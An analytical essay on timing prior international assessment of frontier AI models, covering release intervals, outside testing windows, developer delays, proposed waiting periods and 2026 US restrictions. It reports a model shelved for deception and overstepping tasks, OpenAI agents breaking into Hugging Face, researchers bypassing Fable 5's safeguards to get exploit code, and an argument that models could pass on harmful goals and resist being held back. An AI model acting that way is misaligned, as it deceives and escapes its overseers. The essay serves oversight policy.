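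A model could score only slightly higher on a general index yet cross a dangerous threshold in one ability, because the index averages over many tasks. Other states have most to fear from a few specific abilities, such as attacking software or helping to make biological weapons. The time between large gains on the index is therefore a rough guide to how often overall capability changes, but it cannot show which releases are safe to leave unassessed.

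Models whose weights anyone can download also limit the time available to assess risks. Since January 2026, the best of these models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. An ability that only one company controls at first may therefore be available worldwide before the next large advance.

### Training and internal use before release

The release interval does not measure how long each model takes to make, because developers work on several at once. A company can release a model every seven weeks even if each takes many months. Developers publish few training dates, and most of what is known is inferred from remarks and from the dates on which outsiders first saw a model.

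Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained its Sonnet model nine to twelve months earlier. He did not say which of two versions he meant. The gap between training and release was two to five months if he meant the version released in June 2024, and six to nine months if he meant the October version. Either gap is longer than the present interval between releases.

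OpenAI's early models had similarly long preparation. In August 2022, seven months before launching GPT-4, the company began recruiting outside experts to probe it. From early March 2024, it gave testers snapshots of GPT-4o from "different stages of training and safety mitigation maturity". It launched the model on 13 May, so this last stage of training and safety work took at least ten weeks. Testing continued until late June. Epoch AI dates the first publication about OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to 20 December 2024 and the model's release to 16 April 2025, almost four months later.

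These examples suggest that a testable version usually exists well before the public can use the model. They don't show how long pretraining takes compared with post-training, because the date a model was first tested is not the date pretraining began or post-training ended. Most of the examples are also from 2024 or earlier, and development may have become faster since then.

The best-documented gap between internal use and outside access is six weeks, for Claude Mythos Preview, though this is a single, unusual case. Only selected partners received the preview, so the gap between internal use and public release is at least that long.

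METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, provides more evidence on the gap. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a month. A larger investigation followed at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

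METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress may be slower on less clearly defined work.

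Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models show a jump around Mythos but otherwise no clear change of pace. The acceleration becomes visible only when internal models are included. A foreign government that follows only public releases would therefore learn of a faster pace some time after the developer did.

Faster progress would also widen the gap between internal and public models even if the delay stayed the same. If progress were twice as fast, a model held back for six weeks would be as far ahead of the public one as a model held back for twelve weeks used to be. An affected state would then have less reason to treat the newest public model as a guide to what the developer already has.

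An outside assessor with good access still cannot share everything it learns. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, in order to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The exception for industrial secrets would let a state of origin withhold evidence in much the same way.

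Outside reviews can also appear after the models they cover are no longer the latest. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November and covers models that existed on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By 5 November, Anthropic had published a system card for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR did the review alongside a larger investigation, so the sixteen weeks are not a measure of how long such a review must take.

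### How long outside evaluators have

Most of the available data on testing windows are in Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Chen compiled the list using research by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models listed, then spot-checked and corrected it. The entries mostly quote a developer's system card or an evaluator's report. The table gives the main entries.

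| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various outside testers | About two and a half months (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
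| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

The table's GPT-4o figure covers the whole period before launch in which any tester had access to some version of the model, and a particular tester may have had much less time. Most later entries cover one organisation's work on one or two versions. The apparent fall in testing time from months to days may therefore partly reflect this difference in what was measured.

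Each evaluator's testing periods were consistently short, but they show no general trend over time. METR had about a week for each of three models between September 2024 and February 2025, then two to three weeks for three OpenAI models later in 2025. The UK institute's already short time with Anthropic's models fell to three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. The US government's testing centre had one week for that model, the same as for its predecessor.

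A short testing window can prevent an outside evaluator from formally assessing a model, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first version on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

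Apollo's refusal is unusually informative because evaluators seldom say publicly that they ran out of time. Another evaluator in the same position could run the tests it had ready and publish a narrower result, and readers might not notice what was missing. A few months earlier, Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

### What the testing figures leave out

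Chen includes only models whose developer or evaluator disclosed how long the testing lasted. Many other models had outside tests of unknown length. The list is therefore better evidence that one-week testing windows occur at several leading companies than that one week is the industry average.

The time testers have access to a model is also different from the time they spend testing it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the American centre's one-week window included at least two or three days of red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. For o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks. Both would be correct if OpenAI counted working days, but neither figure shows how many people took part. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, assigned more than 70 experts to GPT-5 over several weeks, which is far more work than a small team could do in the same time.

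Evaluators may also test a different version from the one the public receives. METR examined an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio finished its work on two versions of GPT-5.5 two weeks before the release. The results could overstate the risk if the developer later added safeguards, or understate it if further training improved the model's abilities.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apart from GPT-4o's inferred figure, no testing window in the table clearly reaches that length. METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release, but its active evaluation took three of those weeks, and it is unclear whether its access continued until release day.

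For models released since June 2026, the public dates mostly concern the developers' own tests. OpenAI reported on 18 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach its highest category of cyber risk. It confirmed this on 1 September and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra that month. The announcements gave other governments a few weeks' warning but do not show how long any outside evaluator had access to the model. The period just before a launch is also a less complete measure of outside scrutiny than it once was, because of METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic and the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November.

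### Delayed and cancelled releases in 2026

Competition has not sped up every release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI tied the pace of its development to stronger monitoring, alignment and security. Its reasons were the early findings about Astra and a July incident in which its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

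According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra could, given suitable tools and access, discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. It was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. OpenAI then decided that Astra was safe enough to release with stronger safeguards.

Its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar,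 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

The decision is good evidence that a developer can stop a frontier release at a late stage, even when a competitor may benefit, but weaker evidence that the frontier as a whole slowed down. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before the cancellation. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). Even with the cancellation, successive Astra models came out about two months apart, which is close to an ordinary release interval.

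Later that month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The release dates are consistent with this. OpenAI released its leading models four to eight weeks apart in the first half of the year. The model that the US government had held back in June was released to the public eleven weeks after GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra followed about two months later. But these are only a few intervals, and the government caused part of the longest one.

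OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company statement. A pause in training goes further than a cancelled launch because it also delays later models. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. In the same statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the company proposed that every developer be required to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing an agreed threshold. It argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals.

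## Whether the two timetables must conflict

A six-month standstill period is compatible with a new model every seven weeks, as long as governments can review several models at once. Each model then reaches the public six months later, but developers release models as often as before. The timetables conflict if there are too few assessors to keep reviews from queuing, or if developers must also wait before using new models in their own research. Anthropic adopted a short wait before research use in November 2026, and its chief executive wants the law to require a longer one.

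The argument that prior assessment cannot work for frontier AI has four premises:

1. A state has to finish assessment and consultation before the activity starts.
2. This takes many months.
3. A newer model replaces each frontier model within weeks.
4. Developers cannot delay their releases.

If all four premises were true, a government could finish its review only after the release, or after newer models had made the reviewed one obsolete. Each is partly true, but none is true in the form the argument depends on.

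### What has to wait

International law largely supports the first premise, that assessment comes before the activity. For a frontier model, it does not settle whether the activity begins with training, internal deployment or public release. If only public release has to wait, the developer can meanwhile use the model internally, including to build the next one. If training has to wait, governments must reply before anyone knows what the model can do.

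A rule that covers internal deployment might not need new legal terms. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) examined more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU legal texts. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and a few expressly included internal use. But the broader reading often depends on how the text is interpreted, so a treaty would do better to state which uses it covers.

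### Months for the review, weeks for the model

The evidence that assessment takes many months comes from large construction projects. No government has yet put a frontier model through the full transboundary procedure, so any estimate of how long it would take for AI is a guess.

The mismatch depends heavily on the length of the wait. If a developer released a better model every 49 days, the median that R&D World reported for early 2026, it would usually release at most one successor during the 30 days that Germany normally allowed for a reply under the Espoo Convention. It would release about 3.7 successors during a six-month standstill and about 11 during the eighteen months possible under the Watercourses Convention.

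These figures include every improvement, however small. Large steps in general capability come roughly seven months apart, so a six-month standstill would end before the next one, and an eighteen-month standstill would span two or three.

A review can remain useful after a newer model appears, depending on what it found. If assessors show that a model can break into well-defended computer networks, a stronger successor will probably need at least the same safeguards. A reassuring result goes out of date sooner, because the successor may have crossed a threshold that the older model had not reached. Governments could therefore apply a warning about one model to its successor, but they would need new tests before extending an approval.

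### Later releases and fewer releases

The table shows how a six-month standstill would affect one developer's releases. It assumes that the developer finishes a model every 49 days and keeps working on new ones during the reviews. Each review takes 182 days, and there are enough assessors to start every review on time. In the last column, the review begins on an early checkpoint 120 days before the model is finished.

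| Model | Finished | Release if the review starts when the model is finished | Release if the review starts 120 days earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January | 2 July | 4 March |
| B | 19 February | 20 August | 22 April |
| C | 9 April | 8 October | 10 June |
| D | 28 May | 26 November | 29 July |

In both cases the releases are still 49 days apart. The standstill creates one long gap before model A, and afterwards the developer releases seven or eight models a year, as before. Each model is still delayed, meaning it waits longer for release, but once that gap has passed, throughput, the number of models released in a year, is unchanged.

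The delay still has a lasting effect. When model A reaches the public on 2 July, the developer has three newer models under review and will finish another in two weeks. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress on its index, the public would always be using models about seven points behind the newest. The developer would also earn money from each model six months later than it would without the delay. If it needed that money to train the next model, its throughput could fall too, an effect the table does not include.

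A shortage of assessors reduces throughput more directly. Six developers that each released a model every 49 days would need about 45 reviews a year. If each review took six months, about 22 would be in progress at any time. Ten teams could complete only about 20 reviews a year, leaving about 25 models waiting after the first year. A developer that then submitted another model would wait about fifteen months for its review to begin, and the queue would keep growing.

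If ten teams each took one month per review, the same system could handle 120 models a year. The length of a review therefore determines both how long one model waits and how many models a given staff can assess. Affected states would need staff as well. Forty-five notifications a year is almost one a week, and a government that could not study them would gain little from the right to reply.

A standstill would also reduce throughput if it stopped the developer from starting its next model. Suppose the developer works on one model at a time, needs 49 days for each and must then wait 182 days before beginning another. It would finish one every 231 days, or about 1.6 a year instead of 7.4. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, considers and rejects a rule of this type. Developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.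 Research ideas would also accumulate while training was paused, and the developer could then apply them all at once.

### Starting the clock before the model is finished

In the last column of the table, the developer waits only 62 days after finishing each model, because the other 120 days of the review overlap with training. An overlap that long is plausible, judging by OpenAI's earlier models. A six-month standstill that began when OpenAI first recruited outside experts for GPT-4 would have ended before the model's launch. But one that began with outside testing of GPT-4o would have lasted until almost four months after that model's launch date.

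The earlier the assessment period starts, the less the assessors know about the model's abilities. At the beginning of training, they can examine little more than the developer's plans, data sources and security. Even at an early checkpoint, the safeguards may not exist yet, so nobody can say how well they will resist misuse. An affected state that replied this early would need a right to comment again if later test results differed from the first assessment.

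An early start also works only if the rules treat the checkpoint and the finished model as the same model. Under Wang's proposal, the developer files a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and any further training changes it. The developer may continue training during the wait, but each version must complete its own waiting period before the developer can use it internally for anything except safety tests. This prevents a developer from submitting a weak version for testing and then deploying a stronger one.

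The same strictness would make a six-month standstill very hard to manage. If a developer corrected a fault that an affected state had found, the corrected model would have a new hash and the six months would begin again. Wang's initial wait is only ten days, so a restart adds little delay. A longer standstill would need a looser test, such as one Wang mentions, which starts the clock at any checkpoint sufficiently similar to the deployed model. Developers and foreign governments could easily disagree about what is similar enough, and would probably need an independent assessor to decide.

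Waiting after training also means that a finished model exists for six months, during which someone could steal it. Review during training shortens this period. Waiting before training avoids it, but assessors then have the least evidence about the model.

### Whether developers can wait

Several decisions in 2026 contradict the claim that frontier releases cannot be delayed. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough. He said it had also restricted employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address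 security*).

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, also reports a delay to pretraining.

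Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-month standstill is more than four times as long. A developer that sets its own delay can also end it when a rival catches up, but a legal standstill would take away that choice. The delays of 2026 are therefore good evidence that developers can wait some weeks, but much weaker evidence that they would accept six months.

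Fixed waiting periods are closer to a legal standstill. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the pretraining delay, rejects a halt to AI development but calls for laws to slow it. One concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposed waiting period in full and supports it. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

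The AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer wait in August, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes adding a public-release requirement to Amodei's plan. The table compares these schemes with Wang's.

| Scheme | Length of wait | What the developer may not do meanwhile |
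|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Use a new frontier model for research that improves later models |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | The same, for models with significantly greater capabilities |
| Wang's proposal | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Use a new checkpoint internally for anything except safety tests |
| Patel's proposal | At least 90 days of public use | Use a model to build its successor |
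| Lifland and colleagues' proposal | Perhaps nine months after training | Use a model for AI research and development |

Most of these waits could grow. Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially, and Anthropic's own wait might increase over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Wang expects to need more time because some problems are hard to find in short tests, such as those that arise when many AI agents work together or a model keeps memories over long tasks. In an emergency, Wang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter another model that was already causing damage.

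None of the schemes requires a wait before public release. Under Amodei's proposal, a developer could sell a model on the day it was finished and would only have to keep it out of its own research. The schemes are still relevant to whether developers can wait, because a company racing to build the most capable AI may value research use more than early sales. But Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait only as an experiment, and the longer periods remain proposals.

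A wait of 60 to 90 days would be long enough for part of a transboundary assessment, such as an affected state's reply. Fourteen days would be too short for most governments. But these waiting periods all belong to domestic or company schemes, which do not require anyone to notify another state and give foreign governments no say in what happens when the wait ends. A treaty could add these steps by requiring the developer's home government to share test results at the start of the wait.

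A proposed California law would go further than a fixed wait. State senator Josh Becker and attorney general Rob Bonta introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes its aim as enacting "speed limits" for AI. According to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the bill's text, the bill would limit the share of computing power that developers use for AI research and make them wait before using new models for that research. It could also lead to direct limits on how fast capabilities advance.

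Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill applies to the five fastest-moving developers and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the computing caps every quarter. A separate bill introduced the same day, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the moratorium in the package as temporary and limited to self-improving AI.

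Speed limits would also reduce the mismatch, by slowing developers down. If a developer took six months instead of seven weeks to produce a better model, a six-month review of the current model would finish at about the time the better one was ready. However, the bill is only a proposal, and the speed of developers elsewhere would depend on their own governments.

### How much a wait on research use would slow development

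Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) estimates the effect of such waits with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human. In the forecast, a 60-day wait before each new model is used in the research delays ASI by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days.

The effect is modest because research continues during the wait. The developer's staff use the best model that has already completed its waiting period, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. If research stopped for 60 days after each of seven successive models, the waits alone would add up to 420 days. The forecast delay is still about twice a single wait, probably because slower research postpones each later model and the help it would have given.

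Lifland obtained similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. The agreement with Gould and Bostock adds little confidence, because both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling.

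The forecasts also depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI research works. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain how they estimate when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers. They prefer to measure how much AI already speeds up programming and extend the trend. They previously relied on the length of the coding tasks that models can complete, but they now consider that measure seriously flawed.

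Another important assumption concerns research judgement, the ability to choose good experiments and interpret them well. *AI Takeoff*, by the forum author ronbodkin (2026), presents a variant of the forecast in which AI improves more slowly at judgement that is hard to test. This moved the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. Both versions assume that computing power grows by about 180% a year regardless of progress, so they would miss any effect of waiting on investment.

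If AI contributes less to research than these forecasts assume, waiting to use new models for research would probably cause a shorter delay. A developer might also avoid much of the wait by improving its models in small steps, since Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. Wang's proposal guards against this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small gains eventually add up to a large one.

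The length of a delay is a poor guide to how much it postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will postpone them by only two or three days, although the true figure may be slightly higher. The company's other research continues in the meantime. A 14-day wait before research use would have a much larger effect if it applied to every model. A six-month standstill on public release alone might hardly slow the development of more dangerous models, because the developer could keep using its newest model to build the next.

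Gould and Bostock's forecast suggests that allowing 60 days for a transboundary assessment would slow development by only about four months in total. They are disappointed by this result, because Amodei had hoped that slower development would gain "an extra year or two" to make AI safe. But it is encouraging for the assessment, which is meant to give other states time to study a model and respond.

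### Objections to making developers wait

The most common objection is that rivals in other countries will not wait. If American developers alone had to hold back releases for six months, customers could turn to foreign models. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so the closed products on sale could fall behind them.

Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models Chinese developers train their own on would be less capable and the methods they could steal would be less advanced. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Neither reply would justify a long wait by one country. Lifland thinks that making the risk very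 small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows, and that international coordination is therefore probably necessary.

The objection is weaker against a treaty that binds the home states of all the leading developers, since each developer would then wait the same length of time. But it would return if one of those states stayed outside the treaty, or if states could not verify each other's compliance.

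Even a wait of equal length would burden some developers more than others. A delay to public release would most hurt a company that depends on sales, while a company with large reserves could use the time to improve its next model. A delay to research use would most hurt the company with the best unreleased model. Brinton proposes in *If it's not safe for the public* that companies use only publicly released models for internal research, partly because they could then keep earning revenue. Affected states would also bear some of the burden, because their citizens would get useful models later.

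People who defend computer systems would lose access to new tools as well. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that public release lets a wider range of people guard against misuse. It accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It adds that attackers may have a greater advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, but that in biology developers can more easily make a model refuse dangerous requests without hindering defenders.

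Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview first. This helps other countries only if their defenders are among the recipients, and Anthropic chose the recipients itself. An affected state could use a consultation to request early access for the organisations that protect its hospitals and power grid. A standstill would then give those defenders a head start over attackers.

The same essay makes a more fundamental objection to delaying public release. A developer first uses a new model internally to help create a more capable successor. If the first model has harmful goals, or is loyal to only a small group of people, it may pass those goals or that loyalty on to its successor. By the time the successor is ready for public release, it may be able to hide the problem or resist attempts to hold it back. A review just before release would then come too late. Until the release, the company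 and a few officials would have much more powerful AI than everyone else, and the public would have little idea what was coming.

The essay concludes that governments should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal deployment. This is a serious objection to any transboundary assessment that covers only public release. Under the timetable above, the developer's staff would always have models six months ahead of those available to the affected state's citizens, businesses and independent researchers.

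Brinton used a chart from METR to compare Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on the chart's capability index. Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen, because preparing a model for the public takes effort that a company could put into building the next one.

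The essay acknowledges that its argument has limits. Its author calls the conclusion tentative and thinks the biggest disadvantage of public release may be that other companies can use a released model to speed up their own AI research. Delaying release may also be a political step towards controlling internal use. A standstill would narrow the gap in one respect, because foreign officials would learn about a model before its release and could warn their own public if confidentiality rules allowed it.

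Patel's proposal deals with the gap more directly, but it is hard to combine with a long standstill. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its successor, since a company that cannot stop users from misusing a model probably cannot supervise it in research either. If a model had to complete a six-month standstill before release and then Patel's 90 days of public use, the developer could not use it to build a successor until about nine months after finishing it. Lifland and colleagues proposed the same lag in August, and it is about nineteen times the 14 days that Anthropic has agreed to try.

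## Expedited assessment

An expedited assessment is a prior assessment with shorter deadlines or fewer steps than usual. Developers would wait much less than under a six-month standstill, but governments would have to reach a view within days or weeks. The United States came close to this approach in mid-2026, when it restricted two frontier models and cleared both in under three weeks. Those reviews were domestic and did not include a step for notifying or consulting other states.

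### Ways to save time

Governments can speed up an assessment by shortening deadlines, leaving out steps or treating silence as consent. Shorter deadlines keep every step but give officials less time for each, which is hardest on states with few experts. Leaving out a step saves all the time it would have taken but loses what it would have produced, such as foreign researchers' comments on a safeguard. If silence counts as consent, the procedure continues when a state does not answer. The Watercourses Convention and the Espoo Convention already have rules of this kind.

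A government that has not responded after six months has probably decided not to object, but after ten days it may still be reading. Combining a very short deadline with a rule that treats silence as consent could therefore count governments as consenting when they lacked the staff to reply in time.

### Environmental precedents

Article 19 of the Watercourses Convention allows a state to start work on a project at once if this is "of the utmost urgency" to protect public health, public safety or other equally important interests. The state must send the other states a formal declaration of urgency without delay, along with the relevant data, and promptly consult any of them that asks. It is still bound by its duties to use the river equitably and to prevent significant harm.

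The exception removes the standstill but keeps notification and consultation, though the affected state has less influence once construction is under way. The state of origin initially decides for itself whether the matter is urgent. A court may later disagree, as the International Court of Justice did when Costa Rica claimed that an emergency excused it from assessing a border road.

An ordinary commercial release of a frontier model would be unlikely to meet the conditions of article 19. The case would be stronger for giving a model to the people who defend hospitals and power grids when attackers already have a comparable one. A state of origin could declare that limited access urgent and keep the standstill in place for any wider release.

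The US Department of the Interior went much further in April 2025, when it announced fast procedures for energy and mineral projects, citing the national energy emergency that President Trump had declared in January. The procedures cut an environmental assessment from as much as a year to about 14 days, and a full impact statement from about two years to about 28 days. Environmental groups objected that such short reviews would miss harm and leave the public little chance to comment.

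The department relied on a general emergency to cover a whole class of projects, but article 19 requires the particular project to be urgent. A government that regarded competition in AI as a permanent emergency could treat every frontier release as urgent in the same way, and expedited assessment would become the norm.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (December 2025) would create a common procedure for all sectors and a faster one for strategic sectors, which include data centres and "AI factories". The Commission says that changes to existing environmental directives are outside the proposal's scope, and that the public would keep its rights to information, participation and access to the courts. It expects digital systems and common procedures to save time, and identifies a lack of administrative capacity as one of the main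 obstacles to faster permits.

The text was a proposal that the European Parliament and the Council still had to adopt, and the promise of faster reviews at the same standard comes from the Commission itself. But the Commission's diagnosis fits the Espoo record, where slow translation and diplomatic channels caused much of the delay, and it implies that a shorter deadline achieves little without more staff. The proposal covers data centre construction, so it could speed up the building of facilities where developers train models, but it doesn't provide for any review of the models themselves.

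### The American preview of up to 30 days

The nearest counterpart for frontier AI is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, decides by comparing the model's cyber capabilities with a classified threshold. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select.

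The preview starts only if the developer volunteers and the model is sufficiently capable in cybersecurity. A model that was dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons would not meet the order's test. The agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention foreign governments.

Press reports, such as *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026), often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which is usually earlier. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. Counting from the partner release would also be useful in a transboundary procedure, because Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview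 to partners and never released it to the public.

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days before wider release. Trump called off a signing ceremony for that draft on 21 May, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the change as a cut from 90 days to 30. If the draft's period ran up to public release, as Gizmodo's wording suggests, the two periods end at different events and the real cut may be smaller.

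The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer may decline to take part, or release the model on day 31 whatever the government has found and even if it has not responded. The government could block the release only by using some other legal power. The United States could use the order's timetable for a transboundary assessment, but it would need a separate legal power to impose the prior authorisation that the International Law Commission's articles require.

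### Two restricted models in the summer of 2026

Ten days later, the government used another legal power, export controls. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the restriction as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

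Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then ran its own tests and found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration.

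Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more requests that are harmless. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations, while Anthropic and the government continued to discuss access for others, including foreign partners.

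OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a smoother release. The White House had already been able to preview the model's abilities, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) explains that the company submitted names and the government gave feedback. The White House cleared the general launch after technical testing and talks with the company, according to an Axios report cited in Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began.

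Both cases show that a government can examine a frontier model and obtain a change, or conclude that none is needed, well within 30 days. But the questions were narrow. For Fable 5, officials examined one technique and one fix, with close help from the developer. For GPT-5.6, they had seen the model before the 13 days began. Neither period included written notice to other states or time for them to reply, and the export controls cut foreigners off before anyone consulted their governments.

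The speed also depended on discretion. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Critics also noted that the process had no published criteria and no way to appeal. OpenAI complied but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners". OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying so, but an affected state might agree, since its own defenders also had to wait.

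### A framework that other governments cannot read

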